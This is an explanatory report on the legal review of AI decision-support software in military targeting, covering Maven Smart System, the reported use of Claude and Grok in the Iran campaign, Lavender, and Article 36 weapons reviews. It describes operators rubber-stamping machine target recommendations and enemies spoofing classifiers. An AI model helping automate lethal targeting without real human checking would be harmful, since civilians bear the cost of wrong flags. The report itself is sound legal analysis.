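# Legal Review and Reliability Evidence for AI in Military Targeting

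## How does AI enter a targeting decision, and which rules of war apply?

Military targeting is the process of deciding what to attack, with which weapon and when. Since 2017 the United States has been building artificial intelligence into that process, mostly as software that searches images and other intelligence for possible targets and shows them to a person. Such software is called an AI decision-support system because it analyses data and recommends targets or actions to a person who decides. An autonomous weapon system, by contrast, selects and engages targets without further human action once someone activates it.

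Before a state fields a new weapon, it is supposed to check that using it would be lawful. Lawyers disagree about whether software that only recommends targets needs the same check, and about how reliable its output must be before a soldier may act on it without looking at the evidence himself. Both questions depend on the software's role in the targeting decision and on what the law requires of the people making that decision.

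### The targeting cycle

US joint doctrine divides targeting into six phases, from setting the commander's objectives to assessing the results, and staffs move back and forth between them. This section uses eight simpler steps to show more clearly where software comes in. The example is a truck under camouflage netting that may be carrying a missile launcher.

The first step in targeting is finding the target. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that drones over Iraq and Afghanistan recorded more video than analysts could watch. An executive of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the company's imagery. Computer-vision models now scan such video and imagery and draw a yellow box around anything that resembles an object in their training data.

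The second step is to identify the object. The same models label it, for example as a "launcher", and other software places the image alongside radar returns, intercepted signals and documents about the location. The label is a guess based on resemblance and can be poor. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that in early testing, the Pentagon's main targeting software identified tanks correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In snowfall, the software's accuracy was 30%.

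An analyst who thinks the truck is worth attacking then nominates it, adding it to the list of proposed targets. Software can reduce this to a click. Large language models, the general-purpose text models behind chatbots, may be able to do more here than image classifiers. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer of the Maven programme at the US geospatial intelligence agency, told the journalist Katrina Manson that such models can take in thousands of detections and find patterns across time. A truck returning to the same shed every night would be one such pattern.

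Next, a person validates the nomination by checking that the truck is a launcher and that forces may lawfully attack it. AI can fetch and summarise the evidence for this check. But if the summary relies on the same misread image as the label, the reviewer will see the same mistake in both.

The fifth step is choosing the weapon. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, the software ranks the available aircraft and missiles by time to strike, distance and fuel. US forces have long used computer tools to estimate how many civilians a given weapon would harm, but those models often omit secondary explosions and other knock-on effects.

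The software presents the case, and a commander, advised by military lawyers, then approves or refuses the attack. An operator can order the strike from the same screen. Afterwards, staff use drone and satellite feeds to assess the damage. AI can speed up this assessment too, and any error in it carries over into the next round of targeting.

AI can contribute at every step of a targeting decision, and at most steps someone else then uses its output in their own work. Before a commander is asked to approve a strike on a truck, a model may have found the truck, labelled it and ranked the weapons for hitting it. The commander's approval covers all of that, whether or not he knows which parts a machine did.

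### Recommending and deciding

In principle, a decision-support system is easy to distinguish from an autonomous weapon because a person acts between the system's output and the attack. Just Security notes that public debate has focused on autonomous weapons, although they are only one category of military AI that can affect civilians.

In practice, the line between decision support and an autonomous weapon depends on what the person does. The usual example is Israel's reported use of Lavender, a system that recommended people to target in Gaza. Lavender was decision support by definition, because it fired nothing and a person stood between each recommendation and each strike. But according to the reporting that Just Security cites, operators often treated its recommendations as though they were human decisions. If an operator approves whatever the system proposes, the strikes will contain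 the same share of mistakes as the recommendations, just as they would if an autonomous weapon ran the same software. The evidence about Lavender is press reporting, and operators may well have varied in how they worked. Whatever happened in that case, a system's technical design does not determine how much of the decision people make themselves.

### Three rules for every attack

An attack must satisfy three rules of international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, whatever tools the attacker uses. Additional Protocol I of 1977, a supplement to the Geneva Conventions, contains the standard text of these rules. The United States has never ratified the protocol but accepts versions of all three.

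Distinction means that attackers may direct force only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Image recognition can help distinguish a launcher from a farm truck, but labeling every truck correctly does not establish which trucks are lawful targets. A soldier trying to surrender may look much like one who is not, and a warehouse becomes a military objective because of how the enemy uses it.

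Proportionality concerns incidental harm to civilians from an attack on a lawful target. Under Article 51(5)(b) of the Protocol, an attack is unlawful if the attacker should expect it to cause civilian deaths, injuries or damage to civilian property that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. There is no formula for "excessive". Lawyers ask what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available at the time.

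In 2011 the United States introduced cut-off values for expected civilian deaths, above which a commander had to seek approval from a higher level. A strike below the cut-off could still be disproportionate, but critics worried that officers would treat the number as a permitted quota. By 2018 the Pentagon had dropped the values from its doctrine. Officers could misread software that displays an expected casualty figure next to each target in the same way.

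Article 57 requires attackers to take precautions, which are practical steps to spare civilians. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means and methods that reduce civilian harm, and call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. This duty applies throughout the targeting cycle, from the first detection onward. Proportionality then applies to any civilian harm the attacker still expects after taking these steps.

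Lyngaas reported for CNN in May 2026, in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, that the law makes commanders responsible for targeting decisions but does not explicitly limit where in the process they may use AI. The system's reliability still matters indirectly. Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas that investigators of a mistaken strike would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence, including any AI output. (He was discussing the strike on an Iranian elementary school in Minab, in which nobody has publicly established a role for AI.) An officer probably could not answer that question well without some idea of how often the system is wrong in conditions like those of the strike.

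### Maven Smart System

More is publicly known about Maven Smart System than about any other American system. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to find objects in drone video. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested. The data company Palantir then took over as the main contractor. In March 2026, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven Smart System become a program of record, a formally approved acquisition with its own place in the budget.

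Maven Smart System is more a shared workspace than a single AI model. It puts detections, intelligence, friendly forces and available weapons on one map, and lets users take a target from first sighting to strike order without changing programs. In 2024, the version used by US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Computer-vision models detect potential targets. Language models work through a separate Palantir layer, the Artificial Intelligence Platform, which lets users question documents, build assistants and write small functions without code. CSIS bases its description of these tools partly on unpublished Palantir documents and partly on company demonstrations, one of which showed future capabilities in an invented scenario. These sources are decent evidence of what the product offers, but weaker evidence of how officers use it in war.

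The best evidence that AI saves labour in targeting comes from exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which a targeting cell of about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had used more than 2,000 staff.

The war with Iran, which the Pentagon calls Operation Epic Fury, began in February 2026. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, gave Congress the official account in May. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026) reported over 50,000 users and credited Maven and a companion data platform with enabling US forces to strike "upwards of 13,000 targets" in a matter of weeks. He said the systems had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds", but also that synchronising targeting in Central Command's area took hours instead of weeks. Presumably he was describing different parts of the process,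 but he defined neither, so the two timelines can't be compared with each other or with anyone else's figures.

All of these numbers measure volume or speed. Stanley did not give Congress an error rate, a count of rejected nominations or an estimate of how long a reviewer spent on each target. He wrote that the question was no longer whether the technology works but how to scale it to three million users. His figures reasonably support the claim that it finds and processes targets quickly, but they don't show how often the targets were the right ones.

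### What is known about Claude and Grok

Stanley did not name any language model in Maven when testifying to Congress. The only sworn statement on the subject is a declaration by Stanley that government lawyers filed a month later, on 15 June 2026, when they asked a court to dismiss a lawsuit about air pollution. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, had sued Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, over the gas turbines that power the data centers for its language model, Grok. According to the memorandum in the US Department of Justice's *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026), Grok, working through Maven, had enabled the American military to send "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours".

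Stanley's own statement was more careful than the lawyers' version, which replaced the workflows he described with Grok itself. In a longer quotation published by The Debrief, a news site, Stanley swore that "MSS frontier workflows" (MSS is Maven Smart System) enabled the strikes, and called the result a testament to the efficiency that the government version of Grok made possible. He also listed targeting among the missions that Grok supports, along with intelligence, readiness and recruitment. His statement is sworn evidence that Grok contributed to the workflows behind those strikes, but which steps it performed remains unknown. It might have proposed targets, or it might have summarised reports and drafted paperwork. The Debrief's statement that Grok fired the missiles goes well beyond anything Stanley swore to.

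He also had strong reason to describe Grok's contribution generously, because he was explaining why a court should not cut the power to its data centers. The court did not need to examine his claim. Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit* reports that Judge Debra Brown denied the department's motion in October and held that the national security concerns were not relevant to the case.

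It is fairly well documented that Palantir's software has included Claude, a model made by the AI company Anthropic. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude to classified networks through its platform, and its chief executive, Alex Karp, told reporters in March 2026 that its products "are integrated with Anthropic". CSIS concluded that Claude had powered Maven's language-model functions "to date". Claude's role in the Iran campaign is known only from press reports. Several unnamed sources told Lyngaas that AI tools such as Claude had sifted data and flagged potential targets for commanders. According to *Pentagon reveals Musk's Grok AI used in Iran war* (Gungor, 2026), the Washington Post reported in March that the Pentagon used Claude and Maven in planning the attacks. In Gungor's summary, Maven identified targets and supplied their locations, so Claude's contribution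 remains unclear.

The two accounts are hard to reconcile. CSIS considered it unclear whether any model from Anthropic's competitors would become available in Maven, while Stanley swore that Grok had already been used there during the campaign. Perhaps Claude and Grok were both in use, for different tasks or in different weeks, but no official has publicly said which model did what. The Pentagon has since broken with Anthropic over the company's limits on Claude's use.

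Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that "AI is not making lethal decisions". His statement concerns who approves a strike, so it would still be true if a model found, labeled and nominated every target on a list.

### A hypothetical screening system

The official accounts of the campaign give volumes but no error rates, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a decision-support system screens 10,000 objects a day, of which 100 are lawful targets and 9,900 are not. The system flags the objects it classifies as targets, and human reviewers approve or reject each flag.

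The system can miss a lawful target or flag something that is not one. Suppose it screens 10,000 people and objects, of which 100 are lawful targets, and wrongly flags only 1% of the other 9,900. Even if it finds all 100 lawful targets, reviewers receive 199 flags, and 99 of them are wrong. The system's precision, the share of its flags that are lawful targets, is about 50%. If the reviewers approve everything, as Lavender's operators reportedly tended to, about half of the approved attacks will be directed at people or objects that it is unlawful to attack.

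## Must software that only recommends targets pass a weapons legal review?

If the screening system in this example required a weapons legal review, a lawyer could ask about the 99 wrong flags before an army used the system. Most states have a treaty duty to review new weapons and some of the equipment used alongside them. That duty is best read as covering software that finds or nominates targets, even when a person approves every strike, but governments have not settled the point. The duty does not bind the United States, which reviews weapons under a narrower policy of its own.

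### The duty in Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I applies as soon as a state begins to study, develop, acquire or adopt "a new weapon, means or method of warfare". The state must determine whether using it would, "in some or all circumstances", violate the Protocol or any other rule of international law that applies to that state.

The words "some or all" mean that a reviewer can approve a weapon for some uses and not others. For example, a weapon may be lawful for policing but unlawful in war, or lawful only at a certain range. For the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews*, Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) asked nine governments how they conduct reviews. The Dutch reviewers had approved very few weapons without conditions. Setting conditions is the useful part of the duty for targeting software, because a review will probably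 limit where and how officers may use it.

Over 170 states are party to the Protocol, but fewer than 20 are known to conduct reviews. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) takes the second figure from a 2019 article, so it may be out of date. The figure also omits any states that conduct reviews without public knowledge, and governments usually keep this work secret. Even so, most parties are probably not conducting the reviews they agreed to conduct.

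Nobody outside a government can make it comply with the review requirement. Article 36 (2016), a British campaign group named after the provision, pointed out that states need not show their reviews to anyone and that no international mechanism oversees them. The ICRC's *Legal reviews of weapons, means and methods of warfare involving artificial intelligence*, a blog post that does not give the organisation's official view, cites the drafting record of the Protocol, in which the drafting committee's rapporteur said that a state's own finding that a weapon is lawful has no binding force internationally.

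### Does the duty bind states outside the treaty?

The United States and Israel have not joined the Protocol, so the treaty does not bind them. The duty to review new weapons would still apply to them if it were part of customary international law, which also binds states that have not joined a treaty. Customary law develops when states generally act in a certain way because they believe the law requires it.

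The argument that the review duty is customary law relies mostly on the number of parties to the treaty. International courts have sometimes accepted very wide participation in a treaty as evidence of general practice, and the evidence is stronger if the same duty appears in successive treaties. Buchan finds an earlier version of the review duty in the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, in which states gave up small exploding projectiles.

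But fewer than 20 states are known to follow this practice, which is thin evidence of a universal rule. Lawyers also point to a difficulty called the Baxter paradox: once nearly every state has joined a treaty, few outsiders remain whose behaviour could show that the rule exists independently of it. What those few say therefore carries a lot of weight. The United States has stated that it "does not regard Article 36 as reflecting customary law", and the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* describes legal reviews as a matter of policy. In 2016, Israel told a meeting on autonomous weapons that reviews were the best way for a state to ensure it used only lawful means of warfare, but that Article 36 did not bind it. The claim that Article 36 is already custom looks weak on this evidence.

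Both countries have a practical reason to review weapons anyway. International law forbids every state to use certain weapons, whether or not it has signed a treaty requiring reviews, and it is cheaper to find out that a weapon is prohibited before buying thousands of them. Israel's statement gives more or less this reason. A government that treats reviews as policy rather than a legal duty can also choose what to review and change its mind later, which may be part of the appeal.

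Some lawyers derive a similar duty from Common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, which do bind the United States and Israel. The article requires states "to respect and to ensure respect" for the Conventions. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, took this position in 2019. Sanders and Copeland, writing in the ILA Reporter in 2020, argued that every state must review new weapons, either under Article 36 or to meet a broader duty to use weapons lawfully. Buchan agrees that a state must check a weapon before fielding it, but he thinks this duty is narrower than the one in Article 36 because it begins shortly before fielding instead of at the research stage and concerns only the law of war.

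For targeting software, Common Article 1 may be more useful than the argument about custom because it contains no list of things to review. If a state gives its officers a system whose flags are wrong half the time and never checks its accuracy, it is hard to see how the state is ensuring respect for the rule of distinction, whether or not the software counts as a weapon. But Common Article 1 lets the state decide how to check, so it doesn't guarantee anything like a formal review.

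### When software is part of a weapon

The Protocol does not define "weapon". Lawyers generally use the word for an instrument that can carry out an attack, and Article 49 defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary". A program that labels trucks does no violence, so it is not a weapon by itself. It may still be part of a weapon system, and many states review the whole system, not just the munition.

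The usual test is whether the component is an integral element of the weapon. In a paper on weapons reviews submitted to the UN talks on autonomous weapons in 2017, the Netherlands and Switzerland gave the example of a targeting sensor installed as a critical component of a missile system. Whoever reviews the missile has to consider the sensor too, because a missile that homes on whatever its sensor picks out can be no more discriminating than the sensor.

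Buchan applies the same idea to Iron Dome, the Israeli air defence system, which detects an incoming rocket, predicts where it will land, decides whether to intercept it and guides the interceptor. He regards all of it as one weapon system because it goes from identifying the target to engaging it without interruption.

By contrast, Maven Smart System is probably not part of a weapon system under this test. A missile launched on Maven's recommendation would fly just as well to coordinates from a human analyst, and a person has to act between the recommendation and the launch.

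That answer could change if the software connects directly to the weapon. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, describe experimental programmes in which the software connects to fire control and can aim a weapon at the target for the operator. If the operator only consents, the software does much the same job as the Dutch and Swiss sensor, and a reviewer would have trouble excluding it from the review.

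So the same image classifier could receive a legal review when it is part of a missile but not when it runs on an analyst's screen, though it might mistake the same farm truck for a launcher in both places. The analyst could catch the mistake. That difference matters, but a legal reviewer should ask whether the analyst will catch it, and can't do so if the software is never submitted for review.

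### Targeting software as a means of warfare

Lawyers once used "means of warfare" to mean little more than weapons. Many now follow Justin McClelland, who in 2003 defined it as equipment that isn't itself a weapon but has "a direct impact on the offensive capability" of the force using it. Most of the dispute about decision support is over whether targeting software fits that definition.

Buchan thinks software that only recommends targets must pass a weapons legal review, even though people make the final decision. Lavender and Gospel, its Israeli counterpart for buildings, help a force identify what to attack and therefore affect its capacity to attack. In support, he cites 2023 work by Copeland, Liivoja and Sanders on what weapons reviews can do for autonomous weapons.

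Software that only recommends targets can still increase an army's capacity to attack. An army with 1,000 missiles and ten known targets can make ten useful strikes. If software finds another 500 targets, the army can make 510 with the same missiles. The 18th Airborne Corps exercises suggest that the increase can be very large.

The software's effect can be direct even though nothing happens until someone acts on its recommendation. A rifle scope improves a soldier's aim, but it too does nothing until he pulls the trigger. If "direct" meant that no person could come in between, hardly anything would count as a means of warfare except equipment that is already part of a weapon, and the category would have little purpose.

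The objection that the definition now includes too much is harder to answer. Maps, radios and spreadsheets also inform attacks. An army would attack far less effectively without radios, yet requiring a legal review of every new handset would be absurd.

As worded, Buchan's test for which systems need a review seems to include mapping software that he wants to leave out. He adopts the test from another SIPRI report, published in 2017, under which a surveillance system needs a review if it collects and processes information used in targeting. He then excludes software that maps the battlefield or helps aircraft and ships navigate. But planners routinely use maps in targeting, for instance to see how close a school is to the proposed point of impact.

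Klonowska (2022), in the yearbook chapter *Article 36*, offers a better way to draw the line. She looked at how states have interpreted weapons, means and methods, and derived four criteria from their practice. An item needs a review if it

- makes the law of war harder to apply,
- is integral to military decision-making,
- has a significant effect on operations, and
- contributes to critical offensive capabilities.

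It has to meet all four. A radio arguably meets the last three but not the first, because it transmits an order without changing anyone's view of who is a lawful target. Lavender meets the first as well, because it marks people as suspected fighters, and the lawfulness of attacking them depends on that classification. The officer who receives a name may have no good way to check how the system arrived at it.

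The same criteria would require a legal review for some spreadsheets but not others. A spreadsheet that lists approved targets only stores decisions that people have already made. One that scores a town's residents by whom they telephone, and marks the highest scorers as fighters, serves the same function as Lavender and should get the same review, even though it contains no AI. Software that estimates civilian casualties would probably need a review too, because commanders use its estimates to judge proportionality. Reviewing AI on these grounds therefore means reviewing some older tools as well, which seems reasonable because an officer can rely too heavily on a bad formula as easily as on a bad neural network.

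Klonowska's criteria still leave hard cases, many involving language models. A model that drafts a weekly intelligence briefing probably contributes too little to offensive capability to need a review. But if an officer gives the same model 300 intercepted messages and asks which come from fighters, the answer could determine who goes on the target list. Claude and Grok might or might not need a review, depending on what they did in the Iran campaign. Reviewers would also have to decide which of a model's many uses they were approving.

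Legal advice on individual strikes doesn't replace a review of the software. Article 82 of the Protocol requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders when necessary, but a lawyer advising on a strike sees the case for only one target. Even if half of the system's recommendations were wrong, he couldn't learn that from a single file in which everything looks plausible. Somebody has to compare many recommendations with the truth, preferably before the system is used in war.

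Experts disagree about how formal the check must be. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, reports that most of its experts thought a legal adviser's opinion could replace a formal review. Buchan accepts that commanders can in principle carry out reviews, but doubts that they and their advisers will have the technical knowledge to assess a complex AI system, or be able to reach the engineers who do.

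### Targeting software as a method of warfare

A lawyer who rejects the argument about means still has to consider methods, which concern how a force fights. Buchan limits the term to the structural use of a weapon or other equipment, meaning an established way of fighting rather than the tactics particular troops use on a particular day. His examples include high-altitude bombing and attacks by swarms of AI-enabled drones.

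According to Buchan's summary, Klonowska implies that decision-support systems can be means of warfare but concludes that what matters for Article 36 is that they are at least methods. For example, an army might use machine scores to list suspected fighters, have an analyst confirm each name and pass the confirmed names to strike planners. If it does this thousands of times under standing orders, it has adopted a way of fighting as structural as bombing from high altitude. This seems to be a new method of warfare even if the army drops the same bombs as before.

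Blanchard and Bruun report that the ICRC regards decision-support software as a means of warfare when it is integrated into a weapon platform, and as a method of warfare when it influences how forces use their weapons. Maven would probably be a method.

Treating the practice as a method has an advantage, because the reviewer then has to look at how people use the software. The reviewer can ask how long analysts have for each name, what evidence they see on the screen and whether anyone has told them how often the system is wrong. Those details help determine how many wrong flags lead to attacks. The drawback is that a way of fighting is harder to define than a piece of equipment. Officers under pressure may drop the careful routine the lawyers approved, and no new purchase would alert anyone to the change.

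Either label triggers the same duty to review for states that have joined the Protocol, so they don't need to choose between the two. The choice does matter for a state that reviews only weapons.

### What governments review

Blanchard and Bruun wrote in June 2025 that states and experts had not yet systematically addressed how far Article 36 covers decision-support software. Outsiders therefore have to infer most governments' positions from their general rules on weapons.

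The United States has the narrowest rule of the countries considered here. Pentagon policy requires a legal review when the department acquires "weapons or weapon systems", but not for other means and methods of warfare. A 1979 Army regulation was narrower still, counting only components that directly injure people or damage property as parts of a weapon system. Under that definition, even a missile's targeting sensor might not count, and Maven clearly would not. The regulation is much older than this kind of software and governed only the Army, so it is evidence of the traditional approach but not of what Pentagon lawyers would decide about Maven today.

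The current policy, as quoted, still requires a review of Maven only if those lawyers treat it as part of a weapon system. They may have reviewed it anyway and classified the result. The Pentagon has a separate policy on autonomy in weapon systems, Directive 3000.09.

A narrow rule lets officials tell fairly easily what they must send to the lawyers, and lets the lawyers spend their time on things that injure people directly. But it makes the review depend on how the Pentagon packages its software, which has little to do with how much harm a mistake could cause. The rule is also poor evidence of what Article 36 means, because the United States is not a party to the treaty. Klonowska considers American practice only alongside that of states that are parties, and includes it because the American system is among the oldest and has influenced the others.

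The United Kingdom is a party to Additional Protocol I. According to Klonowska, its 2016 published account of its weapons reviews includes military doctrine among the methods of warfare it reviews. If the British armed forces wrote the use of AI to nominate targets into their doctrine, the doctrine would apparently need a review, even if officials considered the software ordinary office equipment. This is an inference from the general rule, not a stated British position on decision support.

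An internal manual of the Australian Department of Defence, released under freedom-of-information law, requires staff to involve the department's lawyers whenever they study, develop or buy new weapons, means or methods of warfare. The lawyers must complete a review before the item enters service. According to the Lieber Institute's *AWS Legal Review Series*, the Australian Defence Force has since revised its guide for reviewers, which begins with definitions of these terms. Targeting software needs a review in Australia if the department classes it as a means or method of warfare, and the case for a review is easier to make there than in the United States because the Australian rule is broader.

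The Netherlands avoids strict definitions. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that its commission reviews any instrument intended to cause harm or damage, however slight. One could argue that this excludes a program that only recommends targets, because the program isn't intended to damage anything, or that it includes the program, because its whole purpose is to help destroy targets. A joint Dutch-Swiss paper settles the question for a sensor built into a missile, but not for a program on a separate screen. If the commission did review such a program, any conditions it recommended could become binding, because the armed forces must follow the defence minister's decision on its advice.

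Israel's 2016 statement supports reviews of new weapons in general terms. It came years before the press reported on Lavender and Gospel, and it does not establish whether Israel reviewed either system or thinks a review was necessary.

Germany and Belgium are bound by the same treaty article but define what they review differently. Germany reviews objects that are not weapons but directly influence a force's capacity to attack or defend. It will also consider systems with both civilian and military uses if their intended use clearly contributes to warfare. That could include a commercial language model bought for targeting, though German officials decide case by case. Belgium includes means of warfare in its definition of weapons, which it describes as things designed to put people or equipment out of action. A program that recommends targets fits Germany's wording easily but Belgium's poorly.

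In Belgium, the head of the defence ministry's legal department decides whether a new device falls under the definition before it goes to the review commission. If he decides that a targeting program is just software, the commission will not examine it, and the public will probably never learn that the question came up.

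## What must a legal review of targeting AI establish, and when must it be repeated?

If the Belgian official sends the targeting program to the review commission, its members must decide what to examine. Article 36 doesn't prescribe a review procedure, and in 2016 the campaign group of the same name noted that states had not agreed on any standard for one. Reviewers usually start with a 2006 ICRC guide written mainly with bombs, bullets and mines in mind.

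A review of targeting software should establish the circumstances in which a particular force, with its own analysts, data and procedures, can use it lawfully. The force needs a new review when the evidence behind the approval no longer applies to the system in use, which can happen with AI even when no one has bought or installed anything.

### The steps of a review

The reviewer first needs to know what the system is and what it is for. In its 2006 guide, the ICRC asks for a full technical description and the intended use, including the types of target. For software that detects missile launchers, that would include the model version, the sensors that feed it, and what the analyst sees on screen and may do next. Reviewers assess the normal or expected use and don't have to foresee every misuse.

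The reviewer then checks whether a treaty or customary rule specifically prohibits or restricts the item, as treaties do for poison gas and blinding lasers. None of the treaties on the ICRC's list concerns targeting software, so the result depends on general rules such as the ban on indiscriminate attacks.

Buchan stresses that the reviewer must also consider human rights and environmental law. A program that ranks a city's residents by their phone contacts has to collect those contacts, which raises privacy questions. The European Court of Human Rights has an eight-part test for mass surveillance by states that are parties to the European Convention on Human Rights, and a reviewer trained only in the law of war could easily miss it.

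If no existing rule covers a weapon, the ICRC wants reviewers to consider "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience", which come from the Martens clause. Buchan thinks the clause only helps to interpret other rules. The disagreement matters little for decision support, because the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions already apply to any attack that follows.

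The third step is to examine the technical evidence. The ICRC's list includes the accuracy and reliability of the targeting mechanism, and the ICRC recommends that reviewers have the power to order tests. They will probably need that power. Finding evidence for reviews can take a lot of resources, according to The Strategist's *Keeping up with conflict*, an article on the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's website. A legal office that can't order tests has to work with whatever the project's managers send it. Buchan thinks the lawyers don't need to be engineers but must understand test results well enough to judge them.

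The reviewer can then approve the system, refuse it, approve it with conditions or ask for modifications first. The ICRC says that buying a weapon without a favourable decision is hard to justify. Any conditions should go into the rules of engagement or standard operating procedures, which soldiers already have to follow. Australia's 2024 guide, which Buchan quotes, allows a finding that an item is "generally lawful, but with the following employment considerations". One government that Boulanin and Verbruggen questioned also recommends doctrine and training when its reviewers find a use unlawful.

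### Judging the software together with its users

Most targeting software would easily pass a traditional legal review. Colonel Damian Copeland of the Australian Defence Force explained for the Lieber Institute in March 2024 that such reviews don't normally cover distinction, proportionality and precautions, because commanders apply those rules in each attack. The reviews mostly cover rules about a weapon's effects, such as the ban on unnecessary suffering, which using software on an analyst's screen can hardly violate.

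The United States divides the work in a similar way. *Legal review of cyber weapons, means and methods of warfare*, from NATO's cyber defence centre (CCDCOE), quotes a US government statement that it first checks whether the law of war prohibits a new weapon outright and later reviews each operation. A program whose flags are wrong half the time could pass the first check because a careful force can use it lawfully. The second check, like any legal advice on a single strike, could also miss the problem.

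In *Designing Lawful Military AI*, Assaad and Dorsey (2025) accept that Lavender and Gospel could in principle satisfy the formal criteria of an Article 36 review. They think the problem is mainly how the Israeli military used the systems, which a review of the design alone would not cover.

Copeland's remedy is an additional step called a functional review. For each function that the targeting rules govern, such as telling a launcher from a farm truck, the reviewer determines what standard the law requires. The reviewer then examines how the system performs that function where the force plans to use it, how much human control it needs there and who is responsible. The tests use realistic scenarios with different terrain, weather and tactical situations, so the reviewer may find the system lawful in one setting and unlawful in another.

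The Australian Defence Force added this step to its revised guide and planned a trial of 12 to 24 months, which would have ended by March 2026. Copeland wrote mainly about autonomous weapons, but the Australian guide also applies the step to other new technology. The step suits decision support because it tests what the software does in the targeting process. Reviewers may not have to invent all the scenarios themselves, because *Navigating international humanitarian law in the age of autonomy* (2026), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, announces a compendium of them. These scenarios concern autonomous weapons, so someone would have to add the analyst who receives the output.

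That analyst matters a great deal to the review because, as Blanchard and Bruun point out, a false identification by a decision-support system causes harm only if a person acts on it. A reviewer therefore can't tell from the software's accuracy alone how often the force will attack the wrong target. Ten rested analysts with a mediocre classifier may make fewer mistakes than two exhausted ones with a good classifier.

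Software also can't comply with the targeting rules by itself, because they depend on what people know in a particular case. Buchan gives the example of a soldier who fires blindly into a wood because she hears rustling. That is probably an indiscriminate attack, but it probably isn't one if she is crossing enemy territory and intelligence reports have warned of an attack from that wood. A reviewer can't settle such cases in advance, but can find out whether a system makes it harder for soldiers and commanders to judge them correctly.

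The Israeli system Where's Daddy?, for example, reportedly tracks suspected fighters to their homes, so attacks happen where their families and neighbours are likely to be. Buchan would have reviewers warn commanders of this risk and require a careful estimate of civilian harm before each attack. Commanders would also have to consider waiting until fewer civilians are present or using a less destructive weapon.

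The ICRC blog post on AI lists 16 elements that reviewers might consider, two of which are especially useful for software that ranks people. One is whether the software uses a proxy for a legally relevant characteristic. If a program treats frequent calls to a known fighter as evidence of being a fighter, it may flag the fighter's mother. The other is whether the software in effect reverses the presumption that a person is a civilian. A program that gives everyone in a city a suspicion score could do that if officers treated a high score as something the person had to disprove.

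If a single analyst receives 200 flags in a shift, hasty approvals are predictable, and the reviewer should treat them as part of the system's normal use. A government might object that approving flags without looking at them is misuse, which reviewers need not foresee. That objection is fair for an occasional lapse, but not for hasty approvals that result from the workload.

### Four difficulties with the technical evidence

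Buchan identifies four difficulties that remain even when lawyers work closely with engineers.

The first is opacity. Engineers often can't explain why a neural network gives a particular answer, so he warns that good test results may be "more luck than judgement". Large enough tests make luck an unlikely explanation. A more serious possibility is that the software has learned to recognise something that merely accompanied the launchers in the test images, such as tyre tracks in sand. It would then do well in every desert test and fail on a paved road, and engineers who can't tell what it relies on would find it hard to know where the test results stop applying.

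Unrepresentative data causes a similar problem. A system trained on incomplete, artificial or biased data may behave unpredictably in new surroundings. If the reviewer knows which conditions the data covered, the remedy is fairly simple because approval can be limited to those conditions. For example, a classifier trained only on summer images can be approved for use only in summer.

A system may also keep learning after the force fields it, and develop behaviour that nobody tested. Many models change only when someone installs a new version, so Assaad and Dorsey are too general when they call machine learning models "inherently dynamic". A reviewer can insist on a model that does not change between versions, but even that model can become less accurate if the enemy starts using different vehicles.

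The last difficulty is that an enemy may manipulate the system, either by breaking in and altering it or by changing how something looks to its sensors. Buchan gives the example of a school bus altered so that the software classifies it as a military transport. A reviewer could require confirmation from a second kind of sensor, which the enemy would have to spoof separately.

Buchan expects the technical experts to satisfy the reviewer that a system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they can't, the reviewer may limit the system to defensive use or to stable and predictable environments, or require direct human control at all times. If these measures are impossible or inadequate, the reviewer may have to refuse to approve the system.

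Conditions on human control, defensive use and the operating environment suit autonomous weapons better than decision support. Requiring human control adds little when a person already makes every decision, unless the approval specifies what that person must check. Limiting Maven to defence would rule out much of what the Pentagon uses it for. Limits on the operating environment can help, but only if somebody notices when the environment has changed.

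### When the force needs a new review

Australia and Buchan disagree about what happens after the first approval. Australia's guide extends the review of autonomous weapons from the first idea through purchase to use in the field. Copeland describes three stages, in which lawyers inform the designers about the law, decide whether the weapon is lawful before anyone uses it in conflict, and then monitor it in service. Buchan reports that Copeland, Liivoja and Sanders have also argued for review throughout a weapon's life.

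Buchan thinks Article 36 requires less, because it applies only to "new" weapons, means and methods. In his view, something a state has already reviewed becomes new again only after a material change. Modifying cyber defence software to pursue attackers into their own networks would require another review, but making a drone lighter to save fuel would not. He thinks a state must also repeat the review when its legal obligations change.

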